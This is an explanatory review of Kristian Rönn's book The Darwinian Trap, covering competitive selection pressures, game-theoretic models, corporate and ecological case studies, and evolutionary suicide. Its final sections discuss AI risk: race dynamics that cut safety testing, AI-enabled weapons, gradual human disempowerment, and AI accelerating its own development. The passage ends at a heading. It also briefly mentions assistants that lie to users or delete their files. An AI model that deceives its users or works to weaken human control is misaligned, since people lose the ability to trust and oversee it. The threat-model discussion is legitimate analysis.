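# Darwinian demons and angels: Kristian Rönn's The Darwinian Trap

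## Darwinian demons: how competition rewards harmful behaviour

*The Darwinian Trap* (Crown Currency, September 2024), by Kristian Rönn, is a popular non-fiction book about situations in which people, companies or countries damage things they value because competition favours those who do the damage. Rönn is a Swedish entrepreneur with a background in mathematics, philosophy and computer science. He worked on global catastrophic risks at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later co-founded Normative, which sells software that companies use to calculate their greenhouse gas emissions. He argues that natural selection for short-term success underlies cancer, corporate fraud, overfishing and the nuclear arms race, and that people can escape these situations only by changing what their environment rewards.

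### Pressures, impulses and incentives

A selection pressure is a feature of an environment that makes some traits survive and spread more than others. If hawks spot grey mice more easily than brown ones, the hawks create a selection pressure for brown fur. In the book's Swedish edition (Fri Tanke, 2025), Rönn defines a Darwinian demon as a selection pressure that favours behaviour that is good for survival in the short term but harmful in the long term. His summary of the book on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, is titled *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks* and defines a demon more broadly, as any selection pressure behind short-sighted, goal-oriented behaviour that "can lead to widespread net-negative consequences".

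The publisher's description of the book presents demons as "deeply rooted impulses" and human beings as wired to seek short-term success, whereas Rönn generally treats demons as pressures. The difference matters because a more patient person would have less of an impulse, but a pressure remains even when the person leaves. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Kristian Rönn on Darwinian Traps and How to Escape Them*, a podcast interview, Rönn, who has run a company, gave the example of a board that replaces a chief executive for failing to maximise revenue and is itself under pressure from investors. The publisher's reading has some basis in his first chapter, where he once calls demons evolutionary flaws that make us pursue narrow goals. But his case against blaming "bad apples" makes sense only if demons are pressures. He still writes that people who give in to a pressure and act selfishly should be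 held accountable, as should the system that rewarded it.

Rönn also separates demons, which he says need no designer, from what economists call perverse incentives. His example of a perverse incentive is a scheme that French officials designed in Hanoi in 1902, which paid residents for every rat's tail they handed in. The rat-catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed.

### Selection among social media platforms

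Rönn borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea that natural selection can operate on companies and cultures as well as animals. On this view, a system evolves whenever it meets three conditions, which Rönn illustrates with social media.

- **Variation.** Platforms differ in how they deliver posts and hold their users' attention.
- **Selection.** A platform that introduces infinite scroll (a feed with no bottom), or an algorithm that promotes posts likely to cause outrage, keeps its users for longer. Competitors must adopt something similar or lose ground.
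- **Retention.** The successful features become standard across the industry and stay there.

Harmful features can spread because features are selected only for engagement, which can rise while users grow unhappier. Fitness, in the biological sense, measures success at surviving and being copied, not whether anyone is better off.

Rönn argues that it makes no difference whether a hawk or a newspaper reader does the selecting, so his account still applies when managers and customers choose these things. That seems right about selection but less right about how traits are retained and passed on. A mouse cannot change its fur after seeing a browner mouse, but a platform's managers can copy a competitor's harmful feature within months, so the feature spreads faster than a gene would. Managers can also foresee where the competition is leading and ask for a rule to prevent it.

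### Picher, Oklahoma

Rönn opens the book with Picher, a mining town in north-eastern Oklahoma. In the 1920s its district produced more lead and zinc than anywhere else in the world. Mills crushed the ore, extracted the metal and dumped the rest, known locally as chat, in heaps at the edge of town. By the 1960s the ore had run out. Doctors later found high rates of illness among those who had stayed, and today the town is deserted. Rönn thinks it unlikely that the mine owners wanted any of this. He identifies the demon of Picher as the economic pressure that lets profitable firms survive and drives unprofitable ones out of business.

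Public records support most of Rönn's account. *Celebrating 10 Years of Tribe's Cleanup Partnership at Tar Creek Superfund Site*, Bremer's article for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes chat heaps nearly 200 feet high, which matches Rönn's 60 metres. The companies left more than 300 mines unsealed and switched off the pumps. Groundwater rose through the shafts, and in 1979 the local creek turned orange. The EPA put the area on its list of the country's worst contaminated sites in 1983, and by 2010 almost everyone had left Picher and three neighbouring towns.

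Figures for lead poisoning vary with who did the testing. Rönn writes that 38.3% of Picher's children had raised blood lead in the 1990s, against 2% in the rest of the state. Bremer reports 35% among Native American children in 1994 and over 43% in a study of young schoolchildren, eleven times the state average, which implies a state figure nearer 4%. *Tar Creek Superfund Site*, a page by the Oklahoma Department of Environmental Quality, also gives 43%, for young children across the five mining towns. A federal health report that the EPA cites found 31.2% among children aged one to five in 1996. Rönn's figure falls within this range, but he does not mention that the rate in the federal series fell to 2.8% by 2003, after the authorities had begun replacing contaminated soil in people's yards.

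Lead was not the only reason people left Picher. EPA's *Tar Creek* (2016) reports that 34% of the town lies above old mine workings, which puts that land at risk of collapse. Rönn mentions the sinkholes but omits the tornado that, according to the Tulsa television station KJRH, destroyed dozens of homes before the last residents took buyouts.

It is harder to tell whether Picher shows a demon at work. Grist's *Contaminated Oklahoma Site Highlights Superfund Problems* reports that people believed until 1994 that chat was entirely safe, and children sledded down the heaps. A mining monopoly that believed this would have dumped the same chat, so ignorance is enough to explain this part of the harm. The miners' silicosis supports Rönn's case better. He cites a 1940 film, *Men and Dust*, that showed the disease in the district while the mines were still running. An owner who paid to keep dust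 down would have borne costs that a careless neighbour avoided. But Rönn's prologue gives no example of a mine that failed because it was careful.

The harm in Picher also fell on miners, neighbours and later residents, while the owners kept their profits. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. In a multipolar trap, the competitors all end up worse off, because any competitor who holds back alone loses. Rönn's definition covers both, but the difference affects the remedy. Competitors who are ruining one another have a reason to agree on a limit, while owners who are poisoning other people's children have no such reason until a court or regulator gives them one.

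### Wells Fargo and Goodhart's law

The evidence is much fuller for Rönn's second case, the American bank Wells Fargo, because the bank admitted the facts. From 1998 it focused increasingly on selling more products to existing customers, and it set sales goals for its branch staff to match. The Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* describes how this led thousands of employees to sell millions of accounts and other products under false pretences or without the customer's consent. They forged signatures and moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look used, a practice known inside the bank as "simulated funding". Some altered customers' contact details so that nobody would find out.

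Rönn explains the episode by Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people are rewarded for meeting it. He told The Jim Rutt Show that this happens because what an organisation values is hard to reduce to one number, and gaming the number usually takes less effort than doing the work it stands for. A new account had once been a fair sign of a customer who wanted one, but opening an account was far easier than finding such a customer.

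Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned from outside lawyers, illustrates the law with the share of new checking and savings accounts that received more than a trivial deposit. That share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as the sales goals became harder to reach. After 2013 the bank slowed the growth of the goals and policed its staff more closely, and by 2016 the share had passed 95%. Because the two changes came together, the figures don't show how much of the rise came from slower growth in the goals and how much from stricter checks.

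Selection is easier to find here than in Picher. Employees' tricks varied widely. Staff who missed their goals could lose their jobs, while managers praised the highest sellers and held them up as models. Employees who had cheated blamed this pressure more often than the bonuses, which fits Rönn's picture of survival in a system. The division's leaders knew of the cheating as early as 2002 but made the "bad apples" mistake of treating it as individual misconduct. The bank fired about 5,300 people for sales violations, yet for years it kept the goals in place for those who remained.

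Still, people at the top designed those goals. By Rönn's distinction, that makes the case more like the rat tails of Hanoi than like a pressure that nobody made. Regional managers challenged the targets over the years, and the bank finally dropped them in 2016 with an announcement. Regulators, not the market, corrected the problem through fines and a cap on the bank's total assets, which was lifted only in 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

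### The fishing quota in numbers

Rönn uses the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource ruin it although each acts sensibly, to show why demons are hard to escape. His real example is the Grand Banks cod fishery off Newfoundland, which collapsed from overfishing. His table describes in words the choice between keeping to the quota and overfishing, both when the others keep to it and when they overfish. The numbers below were added to his table to illustrate what each boat earns.

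| | The other keeps the quota | The other overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep the quota** | 3 | 1 |
| **You overfish** | 4 | 2 |

Each boat earns one more by overfishing, whatever the other does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if the other keeps to the quota, and 2 instead of 1 if the other overfishes. Both boats therefore overfish and earn 2 each. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, because neither boat can earn more by changing course alone, but it is inefficient, because both would have earned 3 under the quota.

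The evolutionary version uses the same payoffs. Suppose that a share *x* of a large fleet cooperates by keeping the quota, the rest defect, and boats meet at random. On average, a cooperator earns 3*x* + 1(1 − *x*) = 1 + 2*x*, and a defector earns 4*x* + 2(1 − *x*) = 2 + 2*x*. The defector therefore earns 1 more, however many cooperators there are.

Under the replicator equation, the standard model of such contests, a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its earnings exceed the average. Here, that gives d*x*/d*t* = −*x*(1 − *x*). A fleet that starts with 50% cooperators has 27% after one unit of time, 12% after two and about 5% after three. The length of a unit depends on how quickly boat owners go bankrupt or copy their neighbours. Average earnings are 2 + *x*, so they fall from 2.5 to about 2.05 over the three units, even though every defector still earns more than every cooperator.

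Real fisheries do worse than this because cod run out, while the payoffs in the table stay fixed. But the model is too pessimistic in assuming that boats cannot choose their partners and that nobody punishes anyone. A commenter on LessWrong pointed to a paper in which intelligent agents who cooperate with one another can outcompete defectors, and Rönn conceded the point. A fine of more than 1 for overfishing would also reverse the result, turning the demon into what Rönn calls a Darwinian angel, a pressure that rewards cooperation.

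### Moloch, and an older demon

Little of this was new in 2024, and Rönn acknowledges his sources. In 2014 he read "Meditations on Moloch", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who named the hidden incentives that lead people to act against their common good after Moloch, a Canaanite god. Rönn writes that he began to see these incentives behind climate change, arms races and fake news, and he founded Normative later that year. Others call much the same thing a "multipolar trap", and his summary lists "race to the bottom" and "social dilemma" as further alternatives.

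Rönn coined the term "Darwinian demons" because he wanted a descriptive name that stressed the concept's origin in natural selection. While he was working on the book, Liv Boeree, a science communicator and former poker professional, gave a TED talk that made "Moloch" better known as a name for the same concept. Rönn later told The Jim Rutt Show that he would probably lean towards "Moloch" if he were writing the book now, because he saw no use in having several names for one concept.

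Another drawback of the term "Darwinian demon" is that ecologists were already using it. Coulson, Felmy and colleagues (2022), in *Density dependent environments can select for extremes of body size*, trace it to a 1979 paper by Law and explain it as a hypothetical creature that maximises every component of fitness at once. It would mature immediately after birth, bear endless young and never die. No such creature exists, because every organism faces trade-offs, such as the one between growth and reproduction. Rönn's meaning is nearly the opposite, since his demon is a selection pressure that causes harm through trade-offs.

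### Objections from LessWrong

Readers of the forum said they already knew the material. One suggested that the book's contribution must be to make multipolar traps the central idea, present them as the root of existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival) and propose global coordination through value chains as a solution. Rönn agreed. Much therefore depends on the second point, which is a causal claim. His summary supports it with thirteen short examples, from cancer to grade inflation, each describing a pressure, a behaviour and a harm. None describes a case where the pressure was present but the harm did not appear, so the examples show how widely the pattern can be applied, but not how often it holds.

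Another commenter objected to Rönn's description of evolution as a "universal optimization algorithm", citing the philosopher Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. A third replied that Okasha himself accepts selection as an optimising process, within limits. Rönn said he would happily write "process" instead. Biologists do treat evolution as maximising something, but what it maximises depends on the setting. Coulson and colleagues take it to be a population's growth rate where numbers can rise without limit, and the population size the environment can support where crowding holds numbers down. In the fishing game, selection maximises no such quantity and lowers the fleet's average earnings at every step. Rönn's conclusion still holds despite the objection, and it is clearer without the word "optimization", which suggests that something must be improving.

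The sharpest comment was that Rönn might be using evolution only as an analogy, since nobody explains the business cycle by gene frequencies. In the book, he argues that anything with variation, selection and retention can evolve, whatever it is made of. This holds up fairly well for fishing boats or media companies, which are numerous and fail often, and whose owners copy whoever earns more. The replicator equation can describe this copying as well as it describes breeding. The theory fits nations badly, because there are only about two hundred of them, they seldom die, and they leave nothing much like offspring. Rönn therefore needs historical evidence, beyond the general theory, for his claim that societies which exploit resources ruthlessly outcompete the rest.

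A last difficulty is Rönn's claim that, in a world of limited resources, whoever optimises for one thing and is indifferent to another ends up working against the other "by default". He imagines a company that makes an excellent sponge, measures itself by profit and so neglects its workers and the environment. *Detecting context dependence in the expression of life history trade‐offs* describes a close parallel in biology, where an animal divides its energy among its traits, so more for one means less for another as long as the total stays the same. Rönn's claim likewise requires a fixed total, and the two goals must draw on the same resources. If safety equipment and profit compete for one budget, a company indifferent to safety will underfund it. But a sponge-maker that cuts costs by using less plastic also cuts its waste, even if nobody there cares about waste. Rönn himself gives the largest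 counterexample a few lines earlier, when he credits self-interest in free markets with lifting billions of people out of poverty.

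## Darwinian angels: how cooperation can win, and why it may not last

In the second part of his LessWrong summary, Rönn defines a Darwinian angel as a selection pressure "that fosters mutually beneficial cooperation". He needs the concept because his account of demons, in which competition favours defectors, does not easily explain why genes share a genome, cells form bodies and strangers obey laws.

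### A fine in the fishing game

Suppose an authority fines each boat that overfishes 2. A defector now earns 2 when it meets a cooperator and 0 when it meets another defector, which averages 2*x*. A cooperator still earns 1 + 2*x*, which is 1 more than a defector whatever the others do, and the replicator equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*). A fleet that had fallen to 5% cooperators would climb back to about half after three units of time and to 95% after six.

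The authority must catch more than half of the offenders, because the average fine has to exceed the 1 that a boat gains by overfishing. If the fines leave the fleet, average earnings are 3*x*, so until two-thirds of the boats cooperate, the fleet earns less than the 2 per boat it made when everyone overfished. Sharing the fines equally among all the boats removes that loss and deters overfishing just as well.

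On The Jim Rutt Show, Rönn gave the example of the Baltic Sea, where he credits European Union rules with giving depleted waters a chance to recover. Fishermen respect a quota because a state can fine or imprison them. He added that this moves the problem up to the level of states, which compete with each other under no higher authority.

### Why not everything is cancer

As a teenager, Rönn wrote computer simulations of evolution in which the defectors usually won. He wondered why, if defection works so well, everything isn't cancer. A cancer cell copies itself as fast as it can and takes resources from the rest of the body, so it outcompetes the cells around it. His answer is multi-level selection, in which selection acts on individuals and on the groups they form. Bodies that restrain cancer cells survive and reproduce better than bodies that don't.

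Rönn gives no numbers, but the fishing game without fines can supply them. Take two harbours of 100 boats each, whose boats meet only boats from their own harbour. The first has 90 cooperators and the second has 10. If each kind of boat multiplies in proportion to its earnings, the next generation looks like this:

| | Cooperators before | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|
| **First harbour** | 90% | 87% |
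| **Second harbour** | 10% | 6% |
| **Both together** | 50% | 53% |

Cooperators' share falls within each harbour but can rise overall, because the more cooperative harbour grows faster. Whether it rises depends on how tightly the cooperators cluster. With 80 in one harbour and 20 in the other, their overall share falls from 50% to 47%. If the harbours never mix or split, defectors eventually take over both.

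Bodies avoid that ending partly because each one grows from a single cell, so its cells are genetically almost identical and have little to gain from competing. Bodies also limit cell division, kill faulty cells and divide labour among the rest. Jim Rutt, the show's host, pointed out that cancer mostly strikes people after they have had their children, when selection between bodies has little effect. Nations have no comparable shared origin to keep their interests aligned, so the body is an optimistic model for them.

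Cooperation within a group can also be bad for its members. Rönn made this point to Rutt, giving the example of successful religions that punish people for leaving. His definition of an angel requires mutual benefit, but a group can outcompete other groups without benefiting all its members.

### RNA, membranes and jumping genes

Rönn claims that every major transition in evolution happened because angels suppressed demons. His table lists eight stages, from simple molecules to nations, and pairs a harmful adaptation with a cooperative one at each stage except the last, where the cooperative column has a question mark.

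The second stage concerns RNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions as DNA does. Short strands copy faster than long ones, so they can crowd out the long strands that encode anything useful. Rönn calls this problem Spiegelman's Monster, after an RNA strand that shrank to 218 nucleotides, the units of the genetic code. In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman ran test-tube experiments that supplied viral RNA with a ready-made copying enzyme, so a strand lost nothing by dropping the instructions for making it. Nobody supplied enzymes on the early Earth, so the experiment shows that selection can favor shorter strands, but not that this ever held life back.

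Rönn proposes that the cell membrane solved this problem. In open water, a strand that helps make a useful protein benefits every strand nearby, including the short ones that contribute nothing. Inside a membrane, the benefit stays with the strands that share the compartment. Compartments with working genes then outcompete those full of short strands.

At the next stage, some genes cut themselves out of one place in the genome and insert themselves in another, even when this disrupts the organism. Other genes evolved to suppress these jumping genes. Jumping genes and cancer still exist, so an angel in Rönn's sense can restrain a demon for billions of years without eliminating it.

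The table fits less well at its first stage, where simple organic molecules turn into tar before they can form anything complex. Such molecules don't copy themselves, so they fail Rönn's own test for a system that evolves, and there is no selection pressure. Pairing an obstacle with a solution also doesn't establish that the obstacle delayed the transition. Rönn seems to have become more careful about this. When he reprinted the table in *Replicators, Gods and Buddhist Cosmology* (2025), he relabelled the solutions as "potential" adaptations and wrote that the obstacles "could have" blocked complex life.

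### Five rules for the evolution of cooperation

Rönn bases his general account of when cooperation wins on five rules that the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak published in 2006. In each rule, a cooperator gives someone else a benefit *b* at a cost *c* to itself. In the fishing game, a boat that keeps the quota loses 1 and gives the other boat 2, so *c* = 1 and *b* = 2.

| Mechanism | Cooperation can evolve if | In the fishing game |
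|---|---|---|
| **Kin selection** | *r* > *c*/*b*, where *r* is the chance that two relatives share a gene by descent | Relatives must be closer than brothers, for whom *r* is exactly 1/2 |
| **Direct reciprocity** | *w* > *c*/*b*, where *w* is the chance that the same two will meet again | Two boats must expect to meet more than twice |
| **Indirect reciprocity** | *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the chance of knowing the other's reputation | Boats must know the reputation of more than half of those they meet |
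| **Network reciprocity** | *b*/*c* > *k*, where *k* is the average number of neighbours | Each boat must have fewer than two neighbours on average |
| **Group selection** | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*, where *n* is the largest group size and *m* the number of groups | There must be more groups than boats in a full-sized group |

The two rules about reciprocity each follow from a line of algebra. Suppose everyone plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. Two such players meet 1/(1 − *w*) times on average and earn (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) each. A defector gets *b* once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation earns more when (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, or *w* > *c*/*b*. With reputation, a cooperator among cooperators earns *b* − *c* per meeting, while a defector gets help only from those who don't know its record and earns (1 − *q*)*b*. Cooperation then earns more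 when *q* > *c*/*b*.

Both calculations assume that most people already cooperate. A lone cooperator among defectors gains nothing under either rule, because nobody returns favours or rewards a good reputation. This is awkward for Rönn, whose remedy relies on reputation. The reputation rule can explain how such a system lasts, but not how it starts.

Rönn thinks only multi-level selection and indirect reciprocity can work on a global scale. He argues that kin selection stops at the family, direct reciprocity works between individuals, and network reciprocity needs small groups. He is right about families, and the condition for network reciprocity does get harder to meet as each member has more neighbours. But he dismisses direct reciprocity too quickly. It is a poor way to organise eight billion strangers, but it could work between states, which are few and deal with one another year after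 year.

Rönn also changes what multi-level selection means. In Nowak's model, groups grow, split and replace one another, and no one is punished. For human civilisation, Rönn equates multi-level selection with a dominant global power that punishes defectors. A power with no competitors is not under selection between groups. Its punishments could still work as the fishing fine does, but that would need a separate argument, including why the punisher would behave well.

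### The Fragility of Life Hypothesis

Rönn conjectures that cooperation usually doesn't win in the end, because natural selection tends to destroy the life it produces. He calls this the Fragility of Life Hypothesis. If it is right, life on Earth may have survived through luck.

Rönn adapts an image from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial, grey ones carry manageable risks, and a black ball destroys the civilisation that draws it. Rönn applies this to mutations. Multicellular life was a white ball and viruses were grey, while a black ball would be a mutation that spreads because it gives an immediate advantage and then kills everything. Because selection acts only on present advantage, he suspects that it favours darker and darker balls.

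Rönn's thought experiment has 10 billion sealed rooms, each with its own ecosystem. In every generation, a sixth of the population is born with a "kamikaze gene" that makes its bearers consume resources until the ecosystem in their room dies. After 126 generations, only one room still has life. Its inhabitants see an unbroken history and conclude that life is stable.

The arithmetic works only if each room has a one-in-six chance of dying out in each generation. The expected number of surviving rooms is then 10¹⁰ × (5/6)¹²⁶, or about 1.05, and there is about a 35% chance that none survives. Rönn instead says that a sixth of the population carries the gene, in which case every sizeable room would have carriers from the start and none would last. His point still holds that the last inhabitants would have seen no disasters in 126 generations, despite a 17% risk in each.

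### Evolutionary suicide

Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when a trait spreads and then drives its own population extinct. Rönn's main theoretical example is a model from *Timid Consumers*, which Matsuda and Abrams published in 1994, thirty years before his 2024 post rather than the fifteen he gives. In his account, prey become so good at avoiding predators that they neglect eating and reproducing and die out, and the predators that depend on them then die out too.

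*Evolutionary suicide of prey* (Vitale and Kisdi, 2018) explains how natural selection can make a prey population collapse. Prey that forage less are safer but have fewer young. Each animal's risk from predators is *eβp*/(1 + *eβhn*), where *e* is its foraging effort, *β* the capture rate, *p* the number of predators, *h* the time a predator needs to deal with a catch and *n* the number of prey. When prey are plentiful, most predators are busy eating. As prey become timid and scarce, more predators are searching, so each remaining animal faces a greater risk and selection favours still more timidity. Below a certain point, births no longer make up for deaths and the population collapses.

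This requires *p* to stay high while *n* falls, so the predators must have something else to eat. Matsuda and Abrams found that evolutionary suicide cannot happen if the predators live only on the timid prey, because their own numbers then depend on it. Vitale and Kisdi added a second prey species and found that evolutionary suicide can still happen when the predators depend slightly on the first. The mechanism therefore works in more than one model, but it destroys one species in a community where others are doing well enough to feed its predators.

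More direct evidence comes from laboratory experiments on *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium whose cells gather in tens of thousands when they starve, and a minority turn into hardy spores. Some mutants produce few spores by themselves but more than their share in mixed groups. Rönn writes that such freeriders eventually drive the colony extinct. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* says more cautiously that cheaters have repeatedly spread in experiments, and that in some cases the population crashed or died out. But *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes an experiment by Manhes and Velicer in which cooperators evolved a way to police cheaters after being exploited by them for a long time, which in Rönn's terms means that a Darwinian demon gave rise to an angel.

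His cod example is weaker. He told Rutt that cod evolved to be smaller because small fish slip through nets, that smaller cod were less fertile, and that the population collapsed as a result. But he also uses the collapse of the Grand Banks cod as a textbook case of overfishing. Boats that catch fish faster than the fish can breed will wipe out the population whether or not the fish evolve. To count the collapse as evolutionary suicide, he would have to show that the cod would have survived the same fishing at their old size.

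It is unclear how often any of this happens in nature. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that evolutionary suicide appears in many ecological models, but empirical researchers have given it little attention. Models can also give the opposite result. In *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics*, evolution usually stabilizes a population and only occasionally destroys it. *Indirect evolutionary rescue* describes prey that lose their defences as predators become rare, which saves the predators from extinction.

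### Mass extinctions and the silent sky

For evidence of threats to all life, Rönn relies on the palaeontologist Peter Ward, who argues that living things caused many mass extinctions. About 2.4 billion years ago, cyanobacteria began filling the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to many other organisms. Rönn lists five later episodes, including the extinction 252 million years ago, in which methane-producing bacteria may have heated the climate. He presents most of these biological causes only as possibilities, and in two of the six cases volcanoes came first. The six cases are still his best evidence, because a change in the atmosphere reaches almost everywhere.

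He also cites Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and Drexler, who modelled how long the major evolutionary transitions should take. By his account, the expected times often exceed the habitable lifetime of the Earth by many orders of magnitude, so intelligent life may be extremely rare. That would explain why astronomers have found no sign of aliens. But slow evolution is different from self-destruction. If bacteria survive on a planet for ten billion years without evolving into anything else, life there is very durable. In his 2025 post, Rönn distinguishes "landmines", which cause extinction, from "traps", which leave life stuck. The slowness of the transitions is evidence about traps, although he named his hypothesis as if it were about landmines.

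### Survivorship bias

Rönn compares our position to that of the Allied analysts in the Second World War who wanted to armour bombers where the returning planes had bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald realized that planes hit elsewhere had not come back. Similarly, a planet where all life has died has nobody left to observe its history.

This removes a popular argument for life's resilience, that it has survived on Earth for four billion years. Any observers would find a history of survival behind them, whether life was robust or fragile, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should still think so after learning of that history. Rönn got this nearly right in 2025, when he wrote that the bias gives us no probabilities but should move us towards thinking extinction is more common than Earth's history suggests. But it should move only people who had found that history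 reassuring, and only back to their original view. Wald could go further because the Allies knew how many planes were missing, while nobody knows how many planets have lost their life.

Some philosophers would argue that anyone who finds herself alive in a room should strongly suspect that the rooms are safe. They rely on the self-indication assumption, which holds that a person's own existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. If the rooms were safe, 10 billion of them would still be inhabited, instead of one. The assumption is disputed, but Rönn has to reject it before survival in a room can be even neutral evidence about safety.

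Rönn stretches the bias furthest in his reply to the LessWrong commenter who had pointed to intelligent cooperators beating defectors. He argued that we find ourselves where cooperation is common because complex life, and so observers like us, could not exist without it. That may explain why we see so much cooperation. But the commenter's evidence was a calculation about which agents win, and its result doesn't depend on whether observers survive, so Rönn's reply doesn't answer it.

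### Recovery after a catastrophe

When another reader asked for the best argument against his hypothesis, Rönn gave a good one. If life is diverse enough, a kamikaze mutant will struggle to kill all of it, and the survivors can multiply and settle into a new balance. He cited the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of competing populations, but they offer only modest support because they leave out evolution and so can't rule out another such mutant later.

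The argument from diversity is stronger than Rönn suggests, as his own example of the rooms can illustrate. If each room had ten compartments, each with a one-in-six chance of dying in any generation, and survivors recolonised the empty ones, a room would die only when all ten compartments failed in the same generation. The chance of that is about one in 60 million per generation. After 126 generations, roughly 21,000 of the 10 billion rooms would be dead, whereas without compartments all but one would be.

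The calculation assumes that the compartments fail independently. Rough independence is plausible for a virus or a predator that attacks a few species. But a poisoned atmosphere can reach every compartment at once, so the hypothesis depends heavily on how often life changes a whole planet's chemistry and whether anything can survive the change. On Earth something always has, but because of survivorship bias we can't treat that as evidence that life would survive elsewhere.

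Rönn suggests detailed simulations of evolution and a search for life elsewhere in the solar system. Fossils on Mars would be a start, but they would support his argument only if Martian life had caused its own extinction. Mars could have lost its habitable climate for reasons unrelated to life.

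## The AI race as a Darwinian demon

Rönn thinks AI could turn out to be a cultural version of the kamikaze mutation. On The Jim Rutt Show he described three arms races between societies, for resources, for power and now for intelligence. His LessWrong summary applies the idea to AI, and the argument has four steps:

1. Companies and states compete to build more capable AI, because it brings them money or military power.
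2. Competitors overtake anyone who slows down alone, so nobody can opt out.
3. The people who buy and deploy AI choose systems that serve their own ends over systems that serve everyone.
4. Technical alignment, which means making AI systems reliably act on human values, is therefore not enough, because many people would have reasons not to use the aligned systems.

Rönn concludes that the world also needs what he calls civilizational alignment, meaning global rules and incentives that make it advantageous for companies and governments to adopt AI that respects human values. Without them, he expects the AI equivalent of tax havens, countries that drop their safety rules to attract AI companies. In his heading, he makes the stronger claim that we need civilizational alignment to solve technical alignment. The four steps don't support that claim, since they imply only that a technical solution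 might go unused.

He came closer to supporting it in Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025), an interview with the podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, where he said that the race encourages companies to do less safety testing. He also said that the selection pressure on AI companies is the need for capital and talent, which a company would find harder to attract if it paused. He pointed out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed a statement that AI poses an existential risk, but none had signed an open letter calling for a pause.

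Rönn's example is the OpenAI board's attempt to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Rönn says Altman kept his job by threatening to take the best employees to Microsoft, which was funding the company. He concludes that money wins in the end. But Altman's threat worked because the staff were willing to follow him, so the need for talent could also favour caution if enough employees wanted it.

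### The self-driving car study

For the third step, Rönn cites a 2016 study in *Science*. By his account, most people thought self-driving cars should protect everyone, including pedestrians, even at their passengers' expense, but were "three times less likely" to buy such a car.

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of people in the United States. In the first, 76% of 182 respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian. Respondents wanted to minimise deaths, which isn't quite the same as putting everyone's welfare first.

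"Three times" is roughly right for some of the results. Respondents who imagined riding with a relative gave a median rating of 50 on a 100-point scale for their likelihood of buying a car that protected its passengers, and 19 for one that minimised deaths. But these are ratings, not probabilities, and the gap was smaller in another survey. Its respondents divided 100 points among several kinds of car, and the self-sacrificing car got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for other people to have, and 33 as a car to buy.

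Rönn leaves out the finding most awkward for his remedy. Respondents on average opposed a law requiring cars to make the sacrifice, and their median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could cause more deaths than it prevented by delaying the adoption of cars that crash less often. They also caution that attitudes to such a new question may change, and respondents were not spending real money.

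The dilemma arises because the passenger must make a sacrifice for the pedestrian's safety, but much of what makes AI safe protects the customer. People don't want an assistant that lies to them or deletes their files, so a company can win business by preventing this. Customers have less reason to pay for safeguards against attacks on strangers' computers, and this is the kind of harm for which Rönn's third step is plausible.

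### AI and new weapons

Rönn also argues that AI will make other dangerous technologies possible. The limits of human intelligence have so far kept weapons from becoming even more lethal, and AI could remove those limits. He imagines states racing to build a weapon guaranteed to destroy all life, because it would be the ultimate deterrent. This could happen well before any AI is able to take over the world.

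It is unclear why states would race to build a weapon that would also kill their own citizens. A deterrent works as well for the second state to build it as for the first, and a state that can already retaliate with nuclear weapons would gain little from this one. States seem more likely to compete over a weapon they expect to survive using.

Rönn's evidence that AI can help with weapons is a 2022 drug-discovery study in which the software proposed some 40,000 toxic molecules. This suggests AI can make it much easier to find candidates, but the molecules were only designs on a computer. Someone would still have to make a substance and find a way to use it. The study also provides no evidence about whether states or companies would compete to do so.

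Greenberg asked what AI adds, given that advances in biology were already making such weapons easier to develop. Rönn answered that AI can automate the cycle of experiment and analysis, and that it would start many arms races at once. Greenberg suggested that electricity and the internet had also made inventions possible in every field. Rönn replied that those were tools, whereas intelligence helps an agent achieve its goals in any environment. He doesn't need this distinction for his claim about weapons, because a tool that greatly sped up weapons research would be dangerous too.

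Greenberg also doubted that AI could explain why astronomers see no aliens, because an AI that destroyed its makers might itself spread through the galaxy. Rönn agreed, and guessed that life on other planets had died out before it could build AI. If so, the absence of visible aliens is not evidence that AI destroys civilisations.

### Gradual disempowerment

Rönn also warned on Clearer Thinking that competition would push companies and governments to hand over more and more of their work and decisions to AI. He argued that even a dictator has to keep people alive and working because the regime depends on their labour, and that this reason disappears once AI does the work. He compared humans in such a future to rats in a city, living off what trickles down in a place they neither understand nor control.

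The argument doesn't depend on any AI wanting power, but it does require that AI make decisions better, or at least more cheaply, than people and that governments not insist on human decision-makers.

Rönn worried more about this slow loss of influence than about a sudden loss of control. He thought the slow loss was more likely because each improvement in AI seemed to need exponentially more computing power. But he said he might change his mind, and would not be too surprised by a breakthrough that let AI improve itself. A year later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this was starting to happen. He wrote that progress had been drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

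### Are AI systems wild or domesticated?

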